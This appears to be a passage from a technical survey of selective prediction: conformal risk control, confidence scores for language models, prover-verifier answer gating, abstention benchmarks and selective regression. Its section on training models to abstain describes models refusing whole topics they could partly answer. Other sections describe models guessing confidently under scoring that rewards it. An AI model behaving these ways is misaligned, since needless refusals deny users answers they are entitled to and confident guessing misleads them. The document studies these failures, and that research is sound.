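Conformal risk control instead guarantees a limit on the average loss. It extends conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s. A conformal predictor returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) replaces the chance of missing the right answer with any bounded loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. One such loss is the share of a tumour's pixels that a program fails to mark, which the program can reduce by marking more of the image.

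Let $\lambda$ be the setting that makes the system more cautious, $L_i(\lambda)$ the loss on labelled case $i$, and $B$ the largest possible loss. The method chooses the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The extra $B$ is the loss on the next case, which is assumed to be as large as possible. With 99 labelled cases, a cap of 5% and a largest loss of 1, the labelled losses can total at most 4. With fewer than 19 cases, the extra term alone exceeds the cap.

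The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next case is at most $\alpha$. It requires the labelled cases and the next one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the expectation is over both the labelled sample and the new case, so a designer who draws an unlucky sample may end up with a risk above $\alpha$.

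An experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues on finding polyps in images of the gut shows how often this might happen. They set a cap of 10% on the share of polyp pixels missed and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. The average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the losses were roughly bell-shaped, nearly half of the splits were above 10%, although some of that spread comes from the limited size of the test sets. Under Learn then Test with $\delta = 0.05$, by contrast, at most about one designer in 20 would get a threshold whose true risk is above the cap.

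### Why selection makes this harder

Conformal risk control does not apply directly to selective risk, which is the number of mistakes released divided by the number of answers released. Raising the threshold reduces both numbers, so the ratio can rise, as it did for the ten predictions. The released cases are also no longer a random sample once the designer has used their labels to choose the threshold, because the choice favours thresholds that happen to exclude this sample's mistakes.

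*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) removes the ratio by giving each case a loss of 1 for a released mistake, 0 for a released right answer and $\alpha$ for an abstention. Chow's rule uses the same losses when its loss for abstaining is set to the cap. The average loss is at most $\alpha$ exactly when selective risk is at most $\alpha$. But raising the threshold past a right answer increases its loss from 0 to $\alpha$, which violates the monotonicity condition that conformal risk control relies on. Without that condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, as the 2022 paper proves.

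The 2022 paper also offers a repair, which replaces each case's loss with the largest loss it would have at the current threshold or any stricter one. In selective classification, this repair would make the system abstain on everything. Every right answer would have a loss of $\alpha$, because some stricter threshold withholds it, and every released mistake would still have a loss of 1. The average could therefore never fall below $\alpha$, and the extra term for the next case would always push the total above the cap. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a milder version that takes the worst case of the average loss instead of each case's loss, but the 2022 paper proves that version's guarantee only in the limit of very large samples.

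Angelopoulos's own solution in 2026 is to measure how stable the threshold is. Remove one labelled case, choose the threshold again, and count how many places it moves in the sorted list. If $K$ is the largest such move over all the cases, the expected accuracy of released answers is at least

$$1 - \alpha - \frac{2\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\,E[K]}{n+1}$$

With a cap of 5%, 1,000 labelled cases and an average $K$ of 5, the guaranteed error rate is about 5.95%. A good ranking keeps $K$ small because the error rate crosses the cap only once, at a clear point. If the error rate stays close to the cap over a wide range of thresholds, one case can move the threshold far. Angelopoulos suggests estimating the average $K$ by resampling the labelled data, which is practical but makes the final figure an estimate.

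### Joint certificates

A system can meet a cap on selective risk while answering almost nothing. In the preprint *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Yu and Liu (2026) therefore set a lower bound on coverage too. They also bound the system's utility, which is the value of its released answers minus a penalty for its abstentions.

The method gives each withheld case a value of 0 and each released case its loss minus the cap, $\alpha$. With a cap of 5%, a released mistake has a value of +0.95 and a released right answer −0.05, so it takes 19 right answers to offset one mistake. The average value is at or below zero exactly when selective risk is within the cap. The method can therefore test whether the cap holds without dividing by an uncertain estimate of coverage.

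The procedure takes a fixed list of $m$ pairs of thresholds, with one threshold in each pair for prediction and one for abstention. For every pair, it computes an upper limit on risk and lower limits on coverage and utility. It makes these limits wide enough that they all hold at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. Among the pairs whose limits meet the risk cap and the coverage floor, it picks the one with the highest lower limit on utility. If no pair qualifies, it returns "infeasible". The designer has to choose the list using different data from the data used to compute the limits.

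*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) had already sought to control risk and coverage together. According to Yu and Liu, it needs a loss that never increases with one of its thresholds, and it avoids the uncertain denominator instead of dealing with it. The price of their own more general method is a large sample. If $\pi$ is the coverage floor, the number of labelled cases must be at least

$$\frac{32 \ln(32m/\delta)}{\pi}$$

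For 35 pairs and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 3,200 cases with a floor of 10% and about 32,000 with a floor of 1%.

Yu and Liu's results are mixed. Their limit on risk accounts for how much the losses vary, whereas the Hoeffding bounds they compare it with use only the range of possible losses. On COCO, a collection of photographs where the model labels every pixel, their method certified a median coverage of 22.1% under a 10% cap on risk, and the Hoeffding method certified none. On a similar collection, ADE20K, the Hoeffding method did better by 4.3 percentage points with one model and 10.7 with another. The 1,500 labelled images used there were also too few for Yu and Liu's guarantee to apply. On ImageNet, a stronger version of the Hoeffding method matched their highest certified coverage, though it certified fewer settings at lower coverage.

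In one set of 480 runs on artificial data, the method issued a certificate in 150 and returned "infeasible" in the rest. None of the certificates was violated on test data, so by the formula for zero mistakes, the violation rate is below 2% with 95% confidence.

### Language models that abstain or drop claims

Conformal risk control is easier to apply to language models if the designer controls the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, instead of the error rate among released answers. The loss is then 1 when the system releases a wrong answer and 0 when it answers correctly or abstains. Raising the confidence threshold can withhold wrong answers but never release new ones, so this loss never increases and the method applies without modification.

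However, the average of this loss is the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, which is not selective risk. If a model answers 200 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong, it meets a 5% cap on this measure even though a quarter of its released answers are wrong. The two measures agree only at full coverage, so a guaranteed "error rate" for an abstaining model is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of all questions or only of those answered.

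The same idea can remove individual claims from a longer answer. The designer collects, say, 99 answers, splits each into claims, gives each claim a confidence score, and has someone label it true or false. The system keeps only the claims that score above a threshold, and the loss is 1 if any remaining claim is false. Raising the threshold only removes claims, so this loss never increases either. With a cap of 10%, at most 9 of the 99 answers may still contain a false claim. The designer therefore finds the highest-scoring false claim in each answer and sets the threshold to the tenth highest of these scores.

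On average, at least 90% of new answers will then contain no false claim, if they resemble the labelled ones. But an answer counts as a success even if it has lost all its claims, or just the one the user needed. The designer should therefore also report how much of the original text remains.

Labels are harder to get once a system is in use. Users may report whether a released answer was right, but nobody reports on answers the system withheld. Yu and Liu mention work on online conformal abstention, which controls factual errors in interactive language-model systems with such partial feedback, even when an adversary may choose the questions.

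### Groups and single answers

All these guarantees apply to averages, so a system can meet its cap overall while one group of users gets a much higher error rate, as in the earlier example of easy and hard inputs.

The usual solution is to calibrate each group separately. In Learn then Test, the designer computes a p-value for each group and certifies a threshold only if the largest p-value is small enough. Conformal risk control uses the most cautious setting that any group requires, provided that the loss never increases with caution. Both methods have proofs, but they need labelled data for every group. To certify a 1% error bound for each of 20 groups, with $\delta = 0.05$ for each group taken alone, the designer needs about 300 released answers per group, or 6,000 in total, all of them correct. A separate threshold for each group usually lets the system release more answers than a single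 shared threshold, but the system must then know which group each new case belongs to.

Groups can also overlap, as in Angelopoulos's 2026 paper, which applies its stability approach to correcting predictions of reoffending across race and sex groups. Making groups smaller does not eventually guarantee the error rate for a single answer, because at some point no group has enough labelled cases.

### When the future differs from the sample

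A guarantee can also fail because the cases change. If 10% of the answers a system releases come from a new kind of question that it always gets wrong, a selective risk of 5% rises to 14.5%. A designer could not detect this from the original labelled sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues (2022) prove that the guarantee of conformal risk control weakens gradually, by an amount that depends on the statistical distance between the labelled cases and the new one, but a designer rarely knows this distance.

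Weighting helps if only the mix of cases has changed. Suppose easy questions have an error rate of 2% and hard ones 20%, and hard questions make up 10% of the released answers in the sample but 30% in use. The overall error rate is then 3.8% in the sample and 7.4% in use. Counting each hard case three times and each easy one about 0.78 times gives the right figure. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that conformal risk control keeps its guarantee with such weights if the designer knows them exactly and the relation between inputs and right answers has not changed. They note that the designer can estimate the weights from unlabelled new cases, but leave the effect of estimation errors to later research. Weighting cannot correct for kinds of questions that are missing from the sample.

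There is little evidence that selective guarantees hold under shift. Yu and Liu calibrated on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs on which the network's accuracy was 10.9 percentage points lower. They saw no violations in ten runs, which shows only that the violation rate is below about 26%. They also used fewer labelled images than their theorem requires, and they do not claim that the certificate is robust to shift. They review extensions of conformal risk control to changing data, including *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), but these address the average loss over all cases, not selective risk.

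The remaining option is monitoring, in which the designer regularly labels a random sample of released answers and applies the binomial distribution again. Suppose the cap is 5%, each audit covers 300 answers, and 22 or more mistakes trigger an alarm. If the true rate is still 5%, about one audit in 20 will trigger a false alarm. About 95% of audits will trigger an alarm if the rate has doubled to 10%, but most will not if it has risen only to 6.5%. More frequent audits find problems sooner, but they produce more false alarms unless the designer corrects for the number of audits, just as for the number of thresholds.

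## How does a system know which answers to doubt, and do language models abstain when they should?

A designer can guarantee an error rate by setting a threshold on any confidence score, but if the score mixes wrong answers in with right ones, the system has to withhold most of its answers to meet a low target. The number of answers it must withhold therefore depends mainly on the score. There are several kinds of confidence score, and some need far more computation than others.

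### Common confidence scores

The cheapest score comes from the network's own output. A classifier's last layer gives each category a raw number, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive values that add up to 1:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The score is the largest softmax value. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax values are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the score is 0.67.

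Other scores measure how much the prediction varies. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. If the designer leaves it on afterwards and runs the same input through the network 50 times, the predictions will differ, and a large spread counts as low confidence. The designer can also train several networks from different random starting points, called an ensemble, and average their softmax values. If three of five networks give a category 0.9 and the other two give it 0.2, the average is 0.62, although any of the first three alone would have looked confident.

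A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a probability. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives the answer's log-likelihood. Longer answers tend to have lower likelihoods, so designers often divide the sum by the number of tokens. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested both the sum and this average on multiple-choice questions. The model scores each option, a softmax turns the scores into shares, and the largest share is the confidence score.

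Whether a system sums or averages token log-likelihoods can change which answers it withholds. Suppose a question has two options, each ten tokens long, with summed log-likelihoods of −10 and −15. A softmax over the sums gives the better option 0.99, but a softmax over the averages (−1.0 and −1.5) gives it only 0.62. A second question has one-token options with log-likelihoods of −1 and −2, so both methods give its better option 0.73. The first question therefore ranks above the second with sums but below it with averages.

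A designer can also ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and use the share of samples that give the most common answer as a confidence score. If seven out of eight agree, the score is 0.875. Free text is harder to score because two differently worded answers may mean the same thing, so *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) groups the samples by meaning first. Measuring agreement does not catch a mistake that the model repeats in every sample.

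Two further scores ask the model about its own answer. With stated confidence, the model writes a figure such as "80%" next to the answer. Phalod notes that earlier studies found its reliability to depend strongly on the wording of the request. With self-verification, the model sees the question and its proposed answer and has to reply "True" or "False". The program reads the probabilities of the two replies and computes

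$$\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75.

If an answer should rest on documents, the confidence score can be based on them instead. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) split a scientific claim into conditions that must hold for it to be true. A separate model estimates how strongly the most favourable sentence supports each condition and how strongly the least favourable one contradicts it. The confidence score is the largest absolute difference between these two estimates among the critical conditions. They report that abstaining on low scores substantially reduced errors at moderate coverage. But a single clear condition is enough for a high score. If the evidence strongly supports one critical condition, with a difference of 0.9, and there is no evidence about another, the score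 is 0.9 even though the system's verdict on the claim is "not enough information".

### Ranking and calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are right, so that 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right. Ranking concerns only the order of the scores. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for deciding which answers to withhold. If it gave 0.52 to every right answer and 0.51 to every wrong one, it would be badly calibrated, but a threshold between the two values would withhold all the wrong answers and only those.

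Abstention needs a score that ranks answers well by how likely they are to be right, because the ranking determines the whole risk-coverage curve. Calibration helps the designer choose a point on that curve. If an abstention counts as 0.2 times as bad as a wrong answer, Chow's rule releases answers that are at least 80% likely to be right, but the designer can set the threshold at 0.8 only if the score is calibrated. If it isn't, the designer can still find the right threshold by testing on labelled cases.

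The usual way to improve calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a number $T$ chosen on labelled data. This can change how answers rank by confidence, but only when there are more than two categories. For example, logits of 10, 9 and 0 give a score of 0.73, and logits of 10, 8 and 8 give 0.79. Dividing by 2 reduces the scores to 0.62 and 0.58, which reverses their order. Such changes usually have little effect. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) found in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that temperature scaling made image classifiers better calibrated but hardly changed how well they abstained. They also advise against histogram binning, which gives all scores within a range the same value. Binning may improve calibration, but it creates ties, so the system has to choose among the tied answers at random.

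### Reducing the curve to one number

Researchers often compare scores by the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. For the ten predictions in the first example, this area is 18.9%. A perfect ranking would give 11.3%, and a random one about 40%.

This measure depends on accuracy as well as ranking. A classifier that is right 95% of the time and ranks its answers at random has an area of about 5%, which looks better than the area for a perfect ranking of the ten predictions. Subtracting the area for a perfect ranking gives the "excess" area, which is 7.6 percentage points here. The measure also weights the most confident answers heavily. A single wrong answer among ten adds 29 points to the area when it has the highest score and only 1 point when it has the lowest, because a mistake at the top affects the error rate at every level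 of coverage.

Traub and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, replace selective risk with generalised risk, the share of all cases that receive a wrong answer. This is selective risk multiplied by coverage, the quantity that conformal risk control can limit directly. A mistake at the top then adds 10 points and one at the bottom still adds 1. In a large sample without ties, the area under the new curve is

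$$(1 - \text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Here $a$ is the accuracy at full coverage, and AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The formula holds because the area equals the probability that, of two cases picked at random, the first is wrong and scores higher than the second. If the second is right, this is a ranking mistake, which the first term counts. If both are wrong, the first scores higher half the time.

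As the previous section explained, a low share of wrong answers overall can hide a high error rate among the released ones. Coverage at a fixed risk, the highest coverage at which selective risk stays within a cap, is closer to what a designer needs. However, it can depend heavily on the exact cap. For the ten predictions, lowering the cap from 17% to 16% reduces it from 60% to 30%.

### Why the ideal curve is out of reach

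If a classifier has accuracy $a$, a system that ranks its answers perfectly makes no errors until coverage reaches $a$, because it releases every right answer first. Beyond that point, selective risk at coverage $c$ is $1 - a/c$. The CIFAR-10 network from the first section had an error rate of 6.79% when it answered everything, so a perfect ranking would have kept the error rate at zero up to about 93% coverage. The network's actual error rate at 90% coverage was 2.89%.

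Rabanser and Papernot prove an upper limit on this gap, made up of five terms:

- noise, where the right answer is uncertain even given everything in the input
- a model too simple to find the best answer
- a score that ranks the answers badly
- chance variation in a finite test set
- imperfect training, and differences between the training data and the cases in use.

Noise makes the ideal curve an unfair standard. If every answer has exactly a 70% chance of being right, no score can separate the right answers from the wrong ones, and the best achievable curve is flat at 30% error. The ideal curve would still reach zero error at 70% coverage.

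In the experiments, the gap was larger for smaller networks and for images whose labels people disagreed about. It also grew as the test images became more distorted, and when a cancer detector received images from a different hospital. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most, because averaging changes the order of the answers. But the five terms can affect one another, so the limit does not show exactly how much of a gap each cause explains. For example, a larger network may both give better answers and rank them better.

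Rabanser and Papernot also describe a practical test of the ranking. The designer trains a small extra network to predict the classifier's mistakes from its internal features. If this network predicts them better than the classifier's own confidence does, the ranking can still improve. On CIFAR-10, the extra network gained little. On CIFAR-100 and on a collection of car photographs, it did much better than the softmax score of a single network, but not much better than an ensemble's.

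### Can a language model check its own answers?

Phalod compared self-verification with the two likelihood scores on five fairly small open models. The tests were ARC-Challenge, which consists of difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The strongest results came from Qwen-7B, which has about seven billion parameters.

| Test | Score | Error at 80% coverage | Error at 50% coverage | Coverage at 10% error |
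|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Average likelihood | 36.9% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | Self-verification | 27.1% | 12.1% | 46.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | Summed likelihood | 23.5% | 14.8% | 33.4% |
| TruthfulQA | Average likelihood | 44.4% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| TruthfulQA | Self-verification | 39.5% | 35.1% | 0.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Summed likelihood | 37.5% | 25.7% | 11.8% |

On ARC-Challenge, self-verification did far better than the average likelihood. At 80% coverage, the summed likelihood did better still, with an error rate of 23.5%, and it does not need a second pass through the model. But self-verification and the summed likelihood were judging different answers, so this comparison does not measure ranking alone. Self-verification checked the options with the highest average likelihood, which were right 60.2% of the time. Even a perfect ranking of those answers would have an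 error rate of 24.8% at 80% coverage, so the summed likelihood must have picked better answers to begin with. At 50% coverage, self-verification did better than the summed likelihood despite starting from worse answers. A fairer test would apply self-verification to the options that the summed likelihood picks.

On TruthfulQA, self-verification was only slightly better than the average likelihood. Phalod suggests that a model may detect shaky reasoning but miss a fluent false answer, though the experiments do not establish this. A model that has learned a misconception may well confirm it when asked.

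Other models did worse. On TruthfulQA, TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, gave a right answer a higher self-verification score than a wrong one in only 36% of comparisons, so withholding its low-scoring answers would probably have made the remaining ones less accurate. Prompt wording also mattered, as a smaller Qwen model's figure on the same dataset was 62% with one prompt and 55% with another. All these models are much weaker than current commercial ones, and the questions were all multiple-choice, so the results may not apply to a modern assistant that writes freely.

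### Challenging the answer with a second model

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) uses two models to decide whether to release an answer. A prover chooses an answer and supports it with three to five separate claims. A verifier then accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim. After a challenge, the prover must justify the claim and may change its answer. The exchange ends when the verifier accepts or rejects, or after 12 verifier turns, which counts as a rejection. The system releases an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

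The main test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the verifier. For comparison, Sedoc and colleagues drew eight answers to each question from Sonnet alone and released an answer only when all eight agreed.

| Method | Model calls per question | Coverage | Released answers that were right | Withheld answers that were right |
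|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover and verifier | About 3 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| Same, with at least one challenge | About 6 | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
| Agreement of eight samples | 8 | 72% | 91.5% | 62.5% |

Agreement was more accurate. If it had also released randomly chosen withheld answers until it reached 77% coverage, about 89.6% of all its released answers would have been right, well above the prover and verifier's 84.2%. The main advantage of the prover and verifier is that they need fewer calls.

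The two methods catch different mistakes. Sedoc and colleagues required answers to pass both agreement and the stricter version of the exchange, and 107 did. Of those, 96.3% were right, a higher share than with either method alone, but coverage fell to 54% and the system needed about 14 calls per question. Four of the 107 answers were wrong, so the binomial upper bound on the error rate is still about 8% at 95% confidence.

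A verifier that knows too little can leave the released answers less accurate than the withheld ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions, only 15.2% of the answers that Sonnet and Haiku released were right, compared with about 22% of those they withheld. Sedoc and colleagues think that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess at all. With stronger models (GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier), 59.0% of released answers were right, compared with 31.0% of withheld ones. That separation is useful, but about two in five released answers were still wrong. Sedoc and colleagues say that the collapse of this separation can reveal an unsuitable verifier without known answers, but measuring the separation requires labelled questions.

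### Why models guess

All these methods add a step outside the model that either releases or withholds its answer. In ordinary use, a chatbot often has no such step, so it abstains only when the model itself writes "I don't know".

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that common tests discourage abstention. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it scores about 70 but gives about 30 wrong answers. Developers who choose models by such scores will tend to choose models that guess.

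Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and an abstention earns none. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p - t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The model that guesses on 40 questions now scores 70 − 90 = −20, and the one that abstains still scores 60. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9.

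This is Chow's rule on a different scale. Subtracting each score from 1 and multiplying by $1-t$ gives a loss of 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one, and $1-t$ for an abstention, which is the reject cost. A target of 0.75 gives a reject cost of 0.25. Tests that count only right answers have a target of zero, so their reject cost is 1 and abstaining is as bad as being wrong.

Without a stated target, a model cannot determine how cautious to be. Kalai and colleagues also want the penalty included in the main tests that developers compete on, because a separate hallucination test would leave the other tests rewarding guesses. But better scoring alone would not give a model a good estimate of $p$, so a model that is confident in a wrong answer would still give it.

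### How often models abstain

*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested 20 language models on 20 collections of questions. Many of the questions have no proper answer because they rest on a false premise, leave out necessary information, or ask about things nobody knows. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written instruction helped but did not solve the problem.

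*HalluHard* (2026) tests models in multi-turn conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. It requires models to cite sources for factual claims, then checks whether the sources exist and support the claims. The best system it tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%. This rate doesn't measure abstention directly, but a model could have avoided many of the unsupported claims by leaving them out. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in both tests.

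More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Its main score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores abstentions. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

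The company released a new version in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, answering 68% of all questions correctly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest "hallucination rate", 4%, followed by Carbon with 11%.

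That hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not right, including abstentions, so it differs from selective risk. A model that answers 98 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other two has a hallucination rate of 100% and a selective risk of 2%.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of coverage and selective risk, if the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong and partly right answers are ignored.

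| Model | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 63% | 7% | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 90% | 24% | 2 |

Fable gives more right answers than Carbon, but Carbon is more often right when it answers. Which is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable leads when there is no penalty, while Carbon leads by 8 points with a penalty of 1 and by about 43 with a penalty of 3. These results give only one point on each model's risk-coverage curve. Fable might rank its answers just as well as Carbon does but answer more often, in which case a threshold on its confidence could lower its selective risk.

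Argon's low hallucination rate appears to come with low coverage. Its net score is not among the top three, so by the same arithmetic it can have answered at most about half of the questions.

Artificial Analysis also rewards abstention in its overall ranking of models, much as Kalai and colleagues recommended. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the overall score and avoiding hallucinations another 5%.

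### Training models to abstain

Developers can also train a model to abstain. *R-Tuning* (2023) tests a model on questions with known answers, then trains it to express certainty on those it got right and uncertainty on those it got wrong. *TruthRL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. It gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the scoring rule with a target of 0.5. The paper reports fewer hallucinations than with training that rewards only right answers.

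As a side effect, models may refuse questions they could have answered. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and a refusal earns 0. A model gets 40 out of 100 questions about small companies right but cannot tell which. Answering all of them scores 40 − 60 = −20, so training pushes the model to refuse the whole topic and lose 40 right answers. If the model could pick out 45 questions on which it is right 35 times, answering only those would score 35 − 10 = 25 and lose just five right answers. The second model scores higher under the same reward because it is better at ranking its answers by how likely they are to be right.

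A model may therefore hallucinate less after training because it answers less often, not because it has become better at recognising its mistakes. To tell the difference, a developer can compare error rates at the same coverage before and after training, or require the model to answer the questions it declined and count how many it gets right. A similar count is possible from Sedoc and colleagues' figures for their gate. Their first method withheld 23% of its answers, and 52% of those were right, so users would have lost a correct answer on about one question in eight.

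## What changes when the answer is a number?

A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but a predicted number is almost always slightly off, so the size of the error is what matters. Regression is the prediction of quantities, and selective regression adds the option to abstain.

### Selective regression

Suppose a system predicts the strength of a concrete mix, and its loss is the squared error. Among mixes with the same recorded ingredients $x$, the true strength $Y$ varies around a mean $\mu(x)$ with variance $\sigma^2(x)$. If the system answers $a$, its expected loss is

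$$E[(Y-a)^2 \mid x] = \sigma^2(x) + (\mu(x) - a)^2$$

The second term is zero when $a = \mu(x)$, so the best prediction is the conditional mean. The remaining loss is the conditional variance, $\sigma^2(x)$. By the same reasoning as in Chow's rule, the system should abstain when $\sigma^2(x)$ is above the reject cost $c$. Because $c$ is now in squared units, a designer who thinks an abstention is as bad as an error of 5 megapascals should set it to 25.

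*Regression with reject option and application to kNN* (Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui, 2020) proves this rule and shows how to estimate it. The method fits one model to the quantity and another to the squared errors of the first, which gives an estimated variance for every input. It then computes this variance for a set of inputs and sets the threshold so that the system rejects, say, the 20% of inputs with the highest variance. This step needs no labels because it only controls how often the system abstains. Misjudging a case near the threshold adds little loss, since the extra loss is the difference between its variance and the threshold.

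On measurements of aircraft wing noise, rejecting half of the cases halved the squared error of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. On data on chemicals' toxicity to fish, a different model's error did not fall steadily as it rejected more cases. Denis and colleagues suspected that the model's variance estimates were poor. When they kept its predictions but estimated the variance with a random forest, the error did fall.

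The variance measures only randomness in the quantity itself, so *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) calls the rule "aleatoric". The rule does not detect novel inputs, where the model's prediction may be far from the true mean.

A regression network has no softmax output to use as a confidence score, so in the regression version of SelectiveNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv train the network for a chosen coverage, with one output for the prediction and another that decides whether to answer. On 1,030 concrete mixes, the mean squared error fell from 38.45 at full coverage to 30.48 at 80% and 26.81 at 50%. Using the spread of repeated dropout predictions instead gave errors of 35.53 at 80% and 28.90 at 50%, and needed 200 runs of the network per prediction. But the square root of SelectiveNet's error, which is in megapascals, fell only from 6.2 to 5.2 when it withheld half its answers.

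### Abstention can hurt some groups

Lower coverage can reduce the overall error while increasing it for a minority. Shah, Bu and colleagues found this in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) when they predicted medical expenses from data on 1,000 people. As coverage fell, the error fell for women, who made up two thirds of the sample, and rose for men. The test set had only about 200 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but an artificial example shows how it can happen.

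In that example, the variance rises with one input for 90% of people and falls with it for the remaining 10%. The system has no information about who belongs to which group. At one setting of the other input, the variances are as follows.

| Input | Variance, majority | Variance, minority | Variance the system sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.065 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.185 |

The system keeps the cases with a low input because their overall variance is lower, but for the minority these are the hardest cases. Shah and colleagues prove that no group's error can rise as coverage falls if the features the system uses give the same mean and variance in every group. In the example, the system can achieve this by ignoring the misleading input when it estimates the variance, which slightly raises the overall error. On the insurance data, the error tended to fall for both men and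 women when a network was trained towards the same condition.

### Selective forecasting

In *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) decide which forecasts to withhold by training a model to predict, from a series' recent history, how large the next error will be compared with that series' other errors. On monthly tourism figures, withholding the 40% of forecasts ranked riskiest reduced a relative error measure from 0.288 to 0.215. A perfect ranking would have reduced it to 0.172. Withholding the forecasts with the widest prediction intervals instead raised the error from 0.288 to 0.325. The method ranks forecasts by risk but does not guarantee an error rate.

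A forecast often covers several months, and a user may need an unbroken run of them. In *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horizon Time-series Forecasting*, Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues (2026) derive the best rule for choosing where to stop. For each possible stopping point, the rule adds up the variances of the released months and subtracts a fixed reward for each month. The size of the reward depends on the coverage the designer wants. The system stops where the result is lowest.

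Suppose the reward is 3 and the variances for five months are 1, 2, 4, 1 and 1. The third month isn't worth releasing on its own, but the system releases all five because it cannot release the last two without the third. If the last two also had a variance of 4, it would stop after the second month. Across 24 datasets, choosing where to stop gave a selective risk 7% lower on average than releasing or withholding each forecast whole. Letting the system also choose the starting month reduced the risk by another 2%.

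### Kinds of numerical error

All this work measures a mistake by how far the number is from the true value. That suits a forecast, but an assistant that reports figures from accounts can also copy a figure correctly from the wrong place.

| Kind of error | Correct figure | Reported figure | Difference | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Revenue of \$4.32 billion | \$4.3 billion | \$20 million | 0.5% |
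| Unit | Fee of \$5,000 per board meeting | \$5 | \$4,995 | 99.9% |
| Sign | Sales change of −0.2% | +0.2% | 0.4 points | 200% |
| Period | 2025 revenue of \$4.32 billion | \$4.00 billion (2024) | \$320 million | 7.4% |
| Definition | Net income of \$300 million | \$410 million (operating income) | \$110 million | 37% |

A number's binding is the link between the number and the entity, quantity, period, unit and scope it is said to describe. Errors in the unit, period or definition break this link.

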